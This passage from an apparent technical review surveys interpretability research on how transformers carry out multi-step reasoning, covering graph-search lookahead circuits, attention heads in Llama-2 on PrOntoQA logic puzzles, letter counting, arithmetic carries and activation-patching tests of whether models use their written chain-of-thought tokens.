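Probes supported the first stage. A probe at an edge's target position could identify the whole edge without error after layer 1, but not before it. To test the climb, Brinkmann and colleagues used causal scrubbing, which replaces an activation with one from another input that should carry the same information. If the head in layer 4 only supplies the node three edges above the goal, its output should be interchangeable between any two trees with the same node in that place. Such swaps preserved nearly all of the network's performance when the goal was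 at most five edges away.

### Goals more than five edges away

Five deduction heads can climb at most five edges, but many of the trees are deeper. In one of the paper's examples, the route from root 9 to goal 11 is 9, 1, 5, 13, 15, 0, 6, 12, 10, 11, which has nine edges.

For such trees, the network also climbs from other nodes in parallel, using positions whose own tokens it doesn't need, such as commas. The paper calls these register tokens. They come before the goal in the prompt, so their starting nodes are set without it, mainly by the position. Position 36, for instance, usually starts from node 6 if that node has already appeared and isn't a leaf.

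The last two layers can then join the pieces. In the nine-edge example, the current position has climbed from 11 to 6 by layer 4. If one register token has climbed from 6 to 13 and another from 13 to 9, layers 5 and 6 can attach these two pieces in turn to reach the root.

Brinkmann and colleagues trained a probe that read the partial paths at the register tokens with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.93. They also replaced the activations at these positions after layer 4 with activations from other trees. This had no effect on predictions when the goal was up to four edges away and very little at five, but it clearly harmed them at greater distances.

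When the pieces don't connect, the network falls back on a rule of thumb that favours child nodes that have children, because a leaf is a dead end if the goal is far away. The heads in layers 5 and 6 attend to all edges except those that leave the current node. Each edge they attend to lowers the logit of its target and raises that of its source. Leaves elsewhere in the tree therefore get lower logits, while nodes with both a parent and a child stay roughly the same. The heads skip the edge leading to a child of the current node, so that child's logit isn't lowered, and it rises if the child has children. This rule wouldn't help choose between 4 and 7 at the root of the small tree, because both have children.

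The training data listed the edges in random order, but Brinkmann and colleagues analyzed only prompts that list them from the leaves up to the root. They report that other orders seem to produce similar mechanisms with different register tokens.

### Merging sets of reachable nodes

Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, found a faster algorithm. Their networks received a directed graph without loops, a start node and a goal, and had to output only the next node on a path to the goal. Every position could attend to every other, including later ones, unlike in a normal language model.

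In these networks, each node's vector stores the set of nodes reachable from it within some number of steps. At each layer, attention finds a node at the far end of this set and adds that node's own set. On the path 9→7→3→8, node 9 starts with {7}, node 7 with {3}, and node 3 with {8}. After one merge, node 9 has {7, 3} and node 7 has {3, 8}. After the next, node 9 has {7, 3, 8}. The sets can double at every layer, so ten layers could in principle cover about a thousand steps, while a method that follows one edge per layer would cover at most ten.

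To test for this algorithm, Saparov and colleagues disturbed the attention weights one at a time to find those that mattered, then checked whether an unbroken series of merges led from the nodes on the path to the output. Such merges explained nearly all examples in the trained networks but not in an untrained one. However, the merges often didn't use the largest available sets. A network trained on problems that required up to 12 steps of lookahead could also solve those that required 13 or 14, but no more.

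Brinkmann's network also merges paths, but only from a few positions and only in its last two layers. The two studies use different graphs, attention rules and training data, so they don't show which algorithm a larger model would learn.

Success depends heavily on the training graphs. In randomly generated graphs, one or two steps of lookahead are usually enough to find the right next node, and networks trained on such graphs failed when the task needed more. Saparov and colleagues got nearly perfect results by training on graphs that required every amount of lookahead equally often. On the related task of deciding whether two nodes are connected, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) proved in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* that a simplified transformer with L layers can succeed when no two connected nodes are more than 3ᴸ steps apart. Training on graphs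 within this limit pushes the network towards the exact algorithm, while training on graphs that exceed it pushes the network towards a shortcut based on how many edges each node has.

Even with good data, larger graphs were harder to learn. Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer networks from 14 random starting points for each graph size, and the share that learned the task fell almost to zero as the graphs grew. Larger networks didn't learn more reliably on graphs of 31 nodes.

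### Why next-token training can fail on the first node

A network may have enough layers for the lookahead and still not learn it. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) showed this in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* with star graphs, in which several arms lead out from the start node. The network has to write the arm that ends at the goal. Only the first node after the start requires a choice, because the arms don't branch.

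Language models normally train by teacher forcing, predicting each token from the correct earlier tokens instead of their own output. On a star graph, this makes every node after the first trivial to predict. Given the correct previous node, the network can look up the edge that starts there and copy its other end, as an induction head would. It soon gets these tokens right without using the goal. Only the first node can then teach the network to trace an arm back from its end. That takes several lookups in a row, and the training signal rewards the network only if all of them are right. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that learning this sequence is like searching blindly through every possible combination of operations.

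In their experiments, transformers, including a pretrained GPT-2 large, and Mamba networks learned the training examples perfectly but chose the right arm in new graphs no more often than chance. When the experimenters supplied the first node of a randomly chosen arm, the networks nearly always followed that arm to its end, even if the goal was elsewhere. The same architectures learned the task when they had to write the path backwards from the goal, because each step is then a single lookup.

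Brinkmann's network was also trained with teacher forcing, yet it learned to look ahead, probably because the trees it trained on branch at many heights. A branch just above the goal requires one step of lookahead, and the next one up requires two, so the network can learn short lookaheads before long ones. A star graph branches only at its center, so a network has to look ahead the full length of an arm, with no shorter lookaheads to learn first.

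Frydenlund (2025) tested this kind of explanation in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*. Small networks learned star graphs if some training graphs had extra branches, if the arms varied in length, or if the goal could be any node along an arm. Hiding some of the correct earlier tokens during training also worked. Except for hiding tokens, these changes left the easy lookups available, so the lookups alone don't prevent learning. Each change also gave the network shorter versions of the same problem. But none of the methods worked well on larger graphs.

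One type of scratchpad Frydenlund tried required the network to write the first and last node of every arm as a pair, with the pairs in numerical order, before giving its answer. Only 4 of 80 training runs succeeded. The networks correctly identified which nodes began arms and which ended them, and they learned to sort them, but they couldn't match the two ends of an arm. Matching them only requires following a fixed chain of edges without writing it down, not choosing between arms. Frydenlund concludes that the hard part of the task is reconstructing the arm, not planning. The scratchpad didn't help because the network still had to do this reconstruction internally.

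### When the network has memorised the graph

The networks above receive a new graph in every prompt. If all the training examples come from a single graph, a network can store the graph in its weights and choose the first step from memory. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *ALPINE*, trained transformers on paths through graphs of 100 to 500 nodes, with only the start and the goal in the prompt. In a simplified one-layer network, each possible next node k gets the score

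score(k) = M(current node, k) + V(goal, k)

M is high if the training paths contained an edge from the current node to k, and V is high if k appeared on a training path to the goal. The next node should score high on both. Trained one-layer networks behaved much like this. They attended almost entirely to the goal, and their weights closely matched the edges of the graph.

V records only what occurred in training. Suppose the training paths include A→B→C and C→D→E, and the prompt asks for a path from A to E. M gives B a high score as the next node, but V scores D and E higher than B because B has never appeared on a path to E. Wang and colleagues proved that training keeps lowering the score for a goal and a node that never occurred together, even if a route connects them. In their experiments, accuracy was usually much lower when the answer required joining several training paths, even for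 models with six layers and six heads.

Khona, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Understanding of Stepwise Inference in Transformers*, found that a one-layer network stored the graph in a more graded way. The network adds a vector for the goal to a vector for the current node, then picks the node whose embedding best matches the sum. This rule matched the network's accuracy on 500 new pairs of start and goal (99.8%, against 99.6% for the network). Nodes closer to the goal matched its vector better, so the embeddings roughly encode distances, which also explains why the network preferred short routes. *Spectral Journey* (2025) likewise reports that a network trained to find shortest paths relied on distances between embeddings rather than tracing the path layer by layer.

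In a separate experiment, Khona and colleagues asked networks whether a path between two nodes existed. Networks that wrote out a path first did better than those that answered directly, especially when the training paths were short and the test required longer ones. Writing out the nodes therefore helped the networks join segments they already knew. A rough distance map might help where Wang's separate entries fail, but the two studies didn't compare their networks on the same graphs. During training, Khona's networks first stopped writing edges that don't exist and only later learned to end at the right node.

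### Writing the search before the choice

A model can avoid the long internal climb if it writes something useful before the first node of its answer. In a tree, it can write out the climb (8, 3, 7, 9) and then reverse it. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) shows that a one-layer transformer can learn to do this, including the switch from climbing to reversing at the root.

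This doesn't work as easily in other graphs, where a node may have several parents and a backward path can also run into a dead end. A general method is depth-first search, which moves to any child it hasn't visited, goes back to the parent when none are left, and stops at the goal. On the small tree, the written search could be

9, 4, 2, 4, 6, 4, 9, 7, 1, 7, 3, 5, 3, 8

The written search starts down the wrong branch but still reaches the goal. No step needs lookahead, because each depends only on the current node, its children and the nodes already visited. The search takes 14 written nodes instead of 4.

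Ma and Sojoudi (2026) proved in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* that two layers are enough for this. As in Brinkmann's network, the first layer copies the source of each edge to its target. Without that step, a single layer would have to bring nearly the whole edge list to the current position. In a dense graph of N nodes, the vectors, heads and precision this requires grow with N², compared with about N log N for two layers. Ma and Sojoudi also proved that a two-layer network can learn the procedure from suitable example searches and apply it to new graphs.

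More layers let the network avoid some dead ends. According to the same paper, a network with k layers (three or more) can check whether the goal lies within 1 + 2ᵏ⁻³ steps, which is 3 steps for four layers and 129 for ten. A four-layer network could go straight from 9 to 7 in the small tree. If the goal is beyond this range, the network has to explore.

Learning to search in writing has been harder than one would expect from the proofs. Saparov and colleagues trained networks to continue depth-first searches, and three layers were enough at every graph size they tried. But learning became harder as the graphs grew, and using larger networks didn't make it easier. The same happened when they split each step in two, so the network first picked a visited node with an unvisited child and then named the child.

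Phua, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?*, offer a possible explanation. To know when to go back, a network has to check that it has visited every child of the current node, and these visits are scattered through the text. If it retrieves each visit correctly with probability r, it retrieves all k correctly with probability rᵏ. With r = 0.99, that is 90% for ten children and 37% for a hundred. In their experiments on trees with a single branching node, accuracy followed this curve closely, deviating from it only at 128 children. When they changed the format so that each step listed the children already visited, the problem disappeared.

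Phua and colleagues found another problem in puzzles that require trial and error, such as colouring a graph so that no neighbours share a colour. The decision to give up on a partial solution should depend only on that partial solution, not on how the search reached it. But networks trained on complete search records made different decisions about identical partial solutions with different histories. Blocking attention to earlier decisions, while leaving the original problem and the current state visible, removed the difference. In this setup, separate software worked out the consequences of each choice and wrote down the current state, so the network only had to react to contradictions that the software had already exposed. Recognising a dead end before a contradiction appears is harder, and Phua and colleagues leave it as an open problem.

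*Planning with Transformers* (2026) uses the most explicit format, in which a model searching a maze writes out the whole grid again for every possible next move, marking the current cell and the route so far. Each decision then needs only the latest grid, but the text grows quickly.

Output length limits written search in large models too. *From Pixels to BFS* (2026) gave multimodal models pictures of mazes. The models converted each picture into a grid of text and then tried out paths step by step, using thousands of tokens. They gave up when a path was too long for the token limit. In *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), models that wrote only the solution did about as well on small mazes as smaller models that also wrote out a search, but they fell further behind as the mazes grew.

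Writing down each node therefore saves a network from having to follow a whole chain of edges in one pass, and gives it a record of the nodes it has visited. This helps it choose between branches only when the text before the choice already contains the relevant evidence, such as the path back from the goal or a failed attempt at the other branch. A model that writes only the finished route still has to do all the lookahead for the first node within its layers or rely on a memorised map. If it writes out the whole search, it still has to find the relevant entries in a growing record, and its layers limit how many steps ahead it can look to tell a promising branch from a dead end.

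## Step-by-step circuits in pretrained models: logic, arithmetic and counting

The networks that learned to search graphs had one task and only a few heads, so researchers could test almost every part of them. A pretrained language model has hundreds of heads or more, and a chain of thought in ordinary sentences involves several kinds of work. Dutta and colleagues analyzed such a chain in Llama-2 7B, which has 1,024 heads across 32 layers.

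### Ten small tasks in one solution

The puzzles come from PrOntoQA, a collection by Saparov and He in which invented creatures belong to invented families. For example, given that lempuses are tumpuses, tumpuses are bright, and Max is a lempus, the model must decide whether Max is bright. It has never read about lempuses, so it can't answer from memorised facts. This makes the MLPs less important and lets the researchers focus on attention.

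Six worked examples in the prompt teach the model a fixed format, so each solution has the same ten steps. At each step, the model selects the next name, copies the rest of a statement from the question, or infers a new statement by combining two others.

| Step | Task | Text just before | Word written | Heads kept | Accuracy with only these heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | decide | (start of solution) | Max | 549 | 1.00 |
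| 2 | copy | Max is | lempus | 470 | 0.93 |
| 3 | decide | Max is lempus. | Lempus | 407 | 0.96 |
| 4 | copy | Lempus is | tumpus | 407 | 1.00 |
| 5 | decide | Lempus is tumpus. | Max | 470 | 0.99 |
| 6 | infer | Max is | tumpus | 549 | 0.93 |
| 7 | decide | Max is tumpus. | Tumpus | 549 | 0.94 |
| 8 | copy | Tumpus is | bright | 407 | 0.88 |
| 9 | decide | Tumpus is bright. | Max | 407 | 0.95 |
| 10 | infer | Max is | bright | 361 | 0.91 |

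The last two columns come from an experiment that removed heads. To decide which ones to remove, Dutta and colleagues scored every head on prompts of the form "A is B. B is C. A is", where the next word should be C:

1. Run the model normally and record the probabilities it gives for the next token.
2. At one position, such as that of C, replace the outputs of all the heads with their averages over other inputs. Measure how far the prediction moves from the normal one.
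3. Put back the normal output of a single head and measure the distance again. The head's score is the share of the distance that this removes.

They averaged the scores over three positions, C and both occurrences of B. Most heads scored about the same, with 663 of them between 0.298 and 0.322. The researchers then removed heads from the middle of the range outwards, leaving those with unusually high or low scores. Keeping the high-scoring heads makes sense, but it is less clear why the low-scoring ones should matter, since a low score means that restoring the head hardly helped.

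The cut-offs were chosen to keep accuracy near 0.9 on puzzles the full model had solved, so the informative result is the number of heads the model could lose, between 475 and 663 depending on the step.

Dutta and colleagues expected to find separate circuits for deciding, copying and inferring, and they also scored the heads for the first two tasks. But the set of heads they selected for inference did well at all ten steps, and it used fewer heads than the other two sets. This may be because inference includes the other tasks. To get from A to C, the model has to link A to B, find the statement about B, and copy its ending. As heads were removed, accuracy fell fastest at steps 1 and 6. At step 1, little in the text indicates which statement to start with. Step 6 is the first real inference, whereas at step 10 the question already contains the word "bright".

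Some heads in newer models also have several jobs. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) uses path patching, which replaces only the information that one head passes to another. Three heads in layers 10 and 11 each read facts, rules and the conditions of rules. Deeper heads, mostly in layers 17 to 30, combine this information to choose a rule or premise. The heads with several jobs are mainly those that read information in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and those that make decisions in Qwen models.

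### A change halfway up the network

The lower and upper halves of Llama-2 have different functions. Dutta and colleagues trained probes on pairs of residual streams, one from each creature's position, to find where the model links related creatures. The probes classified each pair by whether the puzzle related the two creatures, explicitly denied a relation, or did neither. The names in the test puzzles did not occur in the training puzzles. Accuracy rose from the first layer, peaked between layers 10 and 15, and then declined. The peak was about as high without any worked examples, so the model seems to link the creatures just by reading the puzzle.

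A linear probe failed to do this, and only a probe with several layers succeeded. Such a probe may do part of the matching itself, so the result shows that the two streams together contain the relation, but not that the model has already computed it.

The researchers then applied the unembedding to each head's output to see which next word it favoured. Heads in the lower half of the model mostly favoured words that didn't follow the current word anywhere in the prompt, while heads after layer 16 increasingly favoured words that did. All the heads that directly wrote the answer to a step were also at layer 16 or later. This method finds only heads whose output already points towards the answer word, so it would miss a head that supplies the answer in a form that a later MLP has to convert.

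### Where the heads find each word

Dutta and colleagues traced where the answer-writing heads get their information, using a network reduced to the heads selected for each step. For each answer-writing head, they found the position it attended to most, decoded the residual stream there, and looked for heads in earlier layers that had written the decoded information. They repeated this until they reached the first layer or the first token.

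In one puzzle, Stella is an impus and impuses are jompuses. When the model had written only "Stella is", seven attention heads wrote the answer, and eight heads had collected "impus" from the question. Later, the model had to infer that Stella is a jompus. By then "jompus" appeared in both the question and a sentence the model had written, and four heads collected it from the question and four from the written sentence.

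The same pattern held more generally. Both inference steps had heads that read the answer from the model's own earlier sentences, and a few heads did so when the model had to decide on "Max" at steps 5 and 9. At the copying steps, the word came from the question. This is partly because the word that a copying step needs isn't in the generated text yet. Step 7 is stronger evidence of a difference, because the model has already written "tumpus" twice by then, but Dutta and colleagues still list it among the steps where the word comes from the question.

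Other heads collected the word from the worked examples, where the same creature plays a different role. These heads were mostly in the lower half of the network and became fewer towards the end of the solution.

Dutta and colleagues conclude that the model uses its chain of thought. They show that attention heads read from it, but they didn't alter the written sentence to see whether the next word changed. It might not have, because four other heads read the same word from the question. The analysis also leaves out the MLPs and covers only successful solutions, and Llama-2 got every step and the final answer right in only 35.9% of these puzzles.

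### Counting letters one at a time

A running count should depend more on the written text, because the question never states it. In Xue and colleagues' letter-counting task, models receive one letter per turn and compare how often two of the letters appear. In the standard version, one appears 22 times and the other 18. Seven models received the same sequences twice, once answering immediately after the last letter and once reasoning first.

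When they answered immediately, the models on average did no better than a coin toss in most conditions. They got worse on longer sequences, even though the counts differed by more (6 in a sequence of 60 letters, compared with 2 in a sequence of 20).

To find out which letters influenced the answer, Xue and colleagues fitted a regression to the results:

y = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_T x_T

Here y is the model's final score for letter A minus its score for letter B, and b is a constant. Each xᵢ is +1 if the letter at position i is A, −1 if it is B, and 0 if it is any other letter. The integration weight wᵢ is how much a letter at position i affects y. A model that counts correctly gives every position the same weight. If the last weight were five times as large as those in the middle, one A at the end would change y as much as five As in the middle.

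The weights for immediate answers had a small peak at the first letter, stayed low through the middle and rose steeply at the end. After reasoning, they were almost equal. The weights describe only behaviour, though, so a low weight in the middle could mean that the model never encoded those letters, lost that information later, or didn't use it when answering.

Despite the equal weights, a reasoning model doesn't read all the letters evenly when it answers. Xue and colleagues recorded attention in the four smaller models, using the heads that attended most to the letters. Attention from the final position went mainly to the first and last letters, whether or not the model had reasoned. In the reasoning traces they examined closely, some attention also went to the counts and conclusions the model had written. This suggests that the model builds the count in its text and then reads the result.

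The researchers chose these traces as illustrations and report that most others they inspected looked similar. They didn't measure how often the pattern occurs or change a written count to see whether the answer changed too. The models might also keep a hidden count as they read the letters, with reasoning only helping them use it. That count could be stored at the last letter, which gets a large share of the final attention. Nobody has probed the hidden states for such a count in this task, although Xue and colleagues cite earlier work on a production model that tracks a running count of characters internally to predict line breaks.

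Feedback alone didn't teach the models to count without reasoning. As they played ten games in one conversation and were told only whether each answer was right, they became more confident, assigned less probability to the correct letter, and relied even more on the last letter.

### Written carries before and after post-training

In long addition, the carry is an intermediate result with a known value at every step. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, followed it through three versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, a model whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage of training:

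- The first had learned from example answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT).
- The second had also learned to prefer the better of two answers (direct preference optimization, or DPO).
- The final model had also gone through reinforcement learning with rewards for answers that a program can check.

Writing out steps helped the final model most, raising its accuracy on sums of two, four and six digits from 86.9% to 93.1%. The SFT model improved from 79.1% to 84.1%, which could be chance, and the DPO model did slightly worse with reasoning. On problems that both the SFT and final models completed, the difference between their gains could also be chance. These figures exclude solutions that never ended, and the final model completed only 63 of the 128 six-digit problems both with and without reasoning.

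To separate writing good steps from using them, Dalton gave each of the three models the others' solutions and let it finish from there. The models did about equally well when given the same solution, and all did best with the final model's solutions. In a second test on 100 problems, the SFT model reached 96% with the final model's solutions and 89% with its own. The later training therefore seems to have improved the solutions the model writes more than its ability to use them.

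Wrong solutions could also mislead the models. In ten cases, the SFT model's reasoning ended in a wrong answer to a problem that both it and the final model could solve without reasoning. When given this reasoning, the SFT model repeated the wrong answer in all ten cases and the final model did so in seven.

Dalton then used probes to look for the carry inside the network. At the end of the question, they predicted the carry into a given column with 71% accuracy for the SFT model and 74% for the final model, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common value. Two thirds of the way through the written solution, accuracy was 57% and 61%, so the probes could detect little about the carry.

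The next step was to change the carry. The sums 28 + 45 = 73 and 21 + 42 = 63 have the same tens digits and the same units digit in the answer, but only the first has a carry into the tens. If one could transfer the missing carry from the second to the first, the model should write 63. Dalton tried this in three ways with matched problems of this kind:

- Moving the activation along the direction the probes had found. This changed the preference for the predicted answer no more than moving it in random directions did.
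- Training a method to find the part of the activation that should be swapped. The part it selected covered about half of the activation's dimensions. On 64 new pairs, the swap produced the predicted answer in 1.6% of cases for the SFT model and 12.5% for the final model.
- Swapping the activations of the eight tokens before the column's calculation at layer 27. This never produced the predicted answer in 64 pairs.

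By contrast, Shih and colleagues could change a written state in a fine-tuned Qwen model by editing a single position, and the next state usually changed to match. Their model had been trained on that one task and could read the edited bit from only one written letter. Olmo usually writes the carry twice, first in something like "write 3, carry 1" and then in "2 + 4 + 1 (carry)", so editing the second leaves the first for higher layers to read. Dalton doesn't test this explanation for the failed swaps, and the carry might also be spread over more layers and positions than these methods covered.

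A different experiment does show that the repetition matters. Dalton blocked attention to parts of the written solution while the model generated the rest. Blocking only the step that used the carry did no more harm than blocking a random step. When Dalton also blocked the step before it, which had produced the carry, the final model's accuracy fell from 92.9% to 53.6%. Blocking two random steps lowered it to 78.6%. However, digits other than the one that needed the carry also changed, and the model more often failed to finish, so a missing carry may not be the only cause of the drop.

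Each written step mainly affects the steps soon after it. Dalton measured how much the predictions for later steps changed when a model couldn't attend to an earlier one. In the final model, the average change was 1.42 nats (a unit of difference between probability distributions) for the next step and 0.02 nats for steps at least eleven places later. Steps that applied a carry or picked out the digits of a number mattered more to the DPO and final models than to the SFT model. The corresponding difference for borrowing in subtraction was weaker. The DPO model gained nothing from reasoning, so a strong response to the written steps doesn't guarantee a better answer.

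The three versions differ in both training data and training method, so the comparison can't show that reinforcement learning itself caused the improvement.

### Splitting activations into features

If an intermediate result is spread across many directions of the activation, it might help to split the activation into simpler parts first. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that does this. It converts an activation x into a longer vector h, whose entries are called features, and then tries to rebuild x from h. Training minimises

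reconstruction error + λ × (sum of the absolute values in h)

The second term pushes most features to zero, and λ sets how strongly. Ideally, each feature that remains active stands for one recognisable thing.

In *How does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2025) applied this to grade-school maths problems with two small models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-2.8B. They ran each problem with and without three worked examples before it in the prompt. They then inserted the values of 20 features from the run with examples into the run without them, and checked the probability of the correct answer. It usually rose in the larger model, but rose and fell unpredictably in the smaller one.

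In the larger model, randomly chosen features often worked better than those that differed most between the two runs. Chen and colleagues infer that the useful information is spread over many moderately active features. But the random features were the control, so this result means the experiment hasn't identified which features carry the reasoning. The researchers also trained a separate autoencoder for each type of prompt. If they matched features across the two by their position in the list, the swap could have mixed up unrelated features.

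They also report that features from the prompt with worked examples were easier to interpret. They had a language model describe each feature and predict when it would be active, then correlated the predictions with the feature's actual activity. In the larger model, the average correlation was 0.056 with worked examples and −0.013 without. The difference is statistically significant, but both values are close to zero, so the descriptions had almost no predictive value.

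More importantly, the activations came only from layer 2 at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any steps. The experiment therefore tests how worked examples change the way a model reads a question, and it can't show whether the model uses its own reasoning later. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, also cites a warning that many supposed reasoning features may respond to the typical wording of a chain of thought instead of the computation.

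### Why redundancy makes circuits hard to prove

For the two-layer networks with iteration heads, researchers could show that the proposed circuit is enough to solve the task. In Llama-2, by contrast, the smallest set of heads that Dutta and colleagues found for any step has 361 members, and about 65,000 pairs of them could pass information to each other. Such a set narrows down which heads to study, but it doesn't specify an algorithm.

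Removing heads one by one is also inconclusive, because other heads can compensate for the missing one. Dutta and colleagues therefore switched off only the heads outside the selected set and traced all the remaining routes at once, so they didn't test whether any single route was necessary.

*Counting Circuits* (2026) describes the same difficulty in vision-language models that count objects in pictures. Patching each of the 784 heads separately identified 43 that clearly affected the answer. The paper describes these as the dominant heads and says a complete circuit is out of reach because of the model's size and backup heads. Patching heads one at a time may miss a head that shares its job with several others, because its individual effect may be too small.

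The text is also redundant. When Llama-2 infers that Stella is a jompus, the word "jompus" appears in the question and in the written step, and sometimes in a worked example. Corrupting all these sources and restoring one at a time would show what each contributes, but only if the model can't infer the word again from other statements. This test is easier in arithmetic, where an experimenter can replace a written number with a false one and calculate what the next line should be if the model uses the false one.

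## Copying an earlier result or computing it again

A model that has written "17 + 25 = 42" and then adds 38 can get the 42 from the written token, from a copy in its hidden states, such as the one at the equals sign, or by adding 17 and 25 again. All three lead to 80, so a correct answer doesn't show which one the model used.

To find out, an experimenter can change the 42 to 43, delete everything after it and let the model continue. A model that reads the token will write 81. If it still writes 80, it got the value from a hidden copy or added the numbers again, and telling these apart requires changing activations instead of text:

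| Source of the 42 | Change the written 42 to 43 | Insert the equals-sign state from a sum of 43 | Insert the states of a 26 at every 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written token | 81 | 80 | 80 |
| Hidden copy at the equals sign | 80 | 81 | 80 |
| Adding 17 and 25 again | 80 | 80 | 81 |

The table assumes that the model relies on a single source, since a second one could hide the effect of changing the first. The experimenter also has to work out in advance what the false value should lead to, a step missing from the experiments with false states in a small state-tracking network.

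### Changing a carry in long multiplication

Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, ran this test on Qwen2.5-1.5B after fine-tuning it on long multiplication of numbers with up to five digits and on finding the largest sum along a path through a grid of numbers, moving only right or down. For the grid, the model writes a table in which each entry is the number in that grid cell plus the larger of the table entries above and to the left.

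Without written steps, the model began to struggle when both factors had three digits, and it failed completely on larger ones. With steps, it was almost always right. It therefore could not recompute a whole long product in a single pass, although it might still recompute a small part of one.

Zhu and colleagues first checked which parts of the chain the model needed by training it on multiplication chains without words, so that "7*8=56, digit 8, carry 5" became "7*8 8 5". The model did about as well as with the full chains, and sometimes better. This works because every remaining token is an operand or a result. In ordinary word problems, it is much harder to tell which tokens hold a result.

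They then replaced the digits too, turning each small multiplication into a single latent token, a placeholder whose input vector encodes the result. In multiplication this vector had 20 entries, ten for the digit and ten for the carry. One trained linear layer turned it into an embedding, and another predicted the next latent token's vector from the model's last hidden state. Accuracy on multiplication was almost the same as with full chains, and higher on five-digit factors. On 4 × 5 grids, where each token had to hold a larger number, accuracy was 9% lower.

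The model needed these stored values at fairly short intervals. When the researchers merged neighbouring entries of a 5 × 5 table into a 3 × 3 table of latent tokens, each new token required up to three compare-and-add operations instead of one. Probes could still read the next value from the hidden states if it had one or two digits, but almost never if it was larger. With or without merging, the value became readable only from around layer 20, which left few layers for a further operation.

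For the swaps, Zhu and colleagues took the model's own solutions to 4 × 4 problems of both kinds and replaced one number with another of the same length. If the number had two or more digits, they kept the first digit so that the false value stayed plausible. They then cut off the rest of the solution and let the model finish. They counted a swap as successful if the final answer was what correct arithmetic would give from the false value.

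In one example, the model was multiplying 8493 by 7. The first step, 3 × 7 = 21, leaves a carry of 2, which the researchers changed to 4. With this carry, the next step gives 9 × 7 + 4 = 67 instead of 65, and the model wrote 59471 for the product instead of 59451. It used the changed carry even though the 21 on the same line contradicted it and the question still contained the correct factors.

Swaps succeeded less often in multiplication than on the grids. The largest group of failures came from shortcuts, mostly when one of the factors was 0 or 1. In one case, the researchers changed a carry from 0 to 9 while the model was working out 7967 × 1000. The next digit changed as it should, but the model then wrote the original result for the whole product. Multiplying by 1 only copies the number, so the model apparently copied 7967 instead of assembling the digits it had just written. In other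 failures, it added the partial products wrongly or miscopied them, which is not evidence that it went back to the question.

Zhu and colleagues compare written values to variables in a computer program, which later steps read and an outsider can overwrite. The comparison is fair for these tasks, except for the shortcuts. But some of the swaps were easy to pass because they replaced the final result in the last line of the chain, which the model only had to copy into its answer. The model had also trained on tens of thousands of solutions in this format, all of them correct, so its training favored relying on them.

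### Whether sub-answers exist before the chain

A model that works out its intermediate results while reading the question could write a chain that merely repeats them. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?*, tested for this in nine pretrained models without fine-tuning them. A typical problem is "A=1+B, B=2+3; A=?". Three worked examples in the prompt show the format of the solution:

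A=1+B, B=2+3, B=5, A=1+B, A=1+5, A=6

Here B is the sub-answer and A is the answer. Kudo and colleagues trained a separate linear probe for every token position, layer and variable, and counted a value as computed once a probe could read it with over 90% accuracy. In Qwen2.5-7B, the best accuracy before the chain was 50.5% for B and 17.9% for A. Inside the chain, it was 100% for both, and B first passed the threshold in the equation "B=5", where the model writes it. Across the nine models, the best accuracy for B before the chain ranged from 28.9% to 67.4%. The probes perfectly read values stated in the question, such as "B=2", before the chain, so the method could find a value that was clearly present.

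*LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) changed its conclusion between versions. The first version, from December 2024, reported that models solve simple subproblems before the chain begins and do the harder calculations while writing it. The version published in March 2026 concludes that models have not derived an answer when they read the question, and that they compute both sub-answers and answers as they write. One revision has the new conclusion in its abstract but still contains the old claim in a passage on related work. The later experiments keep any sum in the probe's training data out of its test data, because a probe that has seen 2 + 3 many times could otherwise learn to do the addition itself.

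Kudo and colleagues then used activation patching to see what happens when the question and the chain disagree. They replaced the hidden states of one equation, four layers at a time, with those from a different problem. A model that relies on the question should write "B=6" when the states of "B=2+4" replace those of the question's "B=2+3". In Qwen2.5-7B, replacing states in the question had almost no effect on the value written for B, but replacing them in the chain's copy of the equation changed it. Most other Qwen models behaved similarly, while in the other model families the question had a weak influence.

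The patching also shows whether the model copies B or computes it again for the next step. To write the 5 in "A=1+5", the model could read "B=5" or compute "B=2+3" again. Only changes to "B=5" had a strong effect, so the model was copying. In general, the changes that had a strong effect were in the equation the model was writing or in the last equation that stated the value it needed.

However, the format makes this outcome likely, because the chain repeats both equations from the question and the model can find everything it needs within the last few tokens. Patching the question but not this copy can't show whether the model would use the question if it couldn't rely on the copy.

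### What a probe before the chain is reading

The 50.5% score falls short of the threshold but is well above what guessing among ten digits would give, which could mean that the model has a rough idea of B before it starts writing. Shalev Merin examined this with Qwen2.5-7B on the same task and argues that such a score can't show on its own whether the model has computed B.

The last token of a question carries traces of almost everything before it. To detect them, Shalev Merin used minimal pairs, prompts that are identical except for one token. Merin made ten versions of a maths question that differed only in the last digit of one number, then subtracted the average of the ten hidden states from each. This removed everything the versions shared, including the wording of the question. A probe on the remainder could read the digit in questions it had never seen, with an average accuracy of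 79% to 88% in three models and above 90% in a fourth, Ouro-1.4B. Irrelevant text left equally clear traces. When a sentence about the number of red benches in a nearby park was added, a probe on Ouro-1.4B could read the colour almost perfectly.

A probe for B at the end of the question might therefore be detecting traces of the 2 and the 3. Shalev Merin's protocol includes several checks for this.

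The first check tests whether the hidden state holds more than copies of the two operands. If it holds only separate traces of them, a linear probe on it can't do better than a linear probe that receives the operands directly. In Kudo's task, the probe's accuracy before the chain was 12 to 38 percentage points above this limit, so the model had combined the operands in some way.

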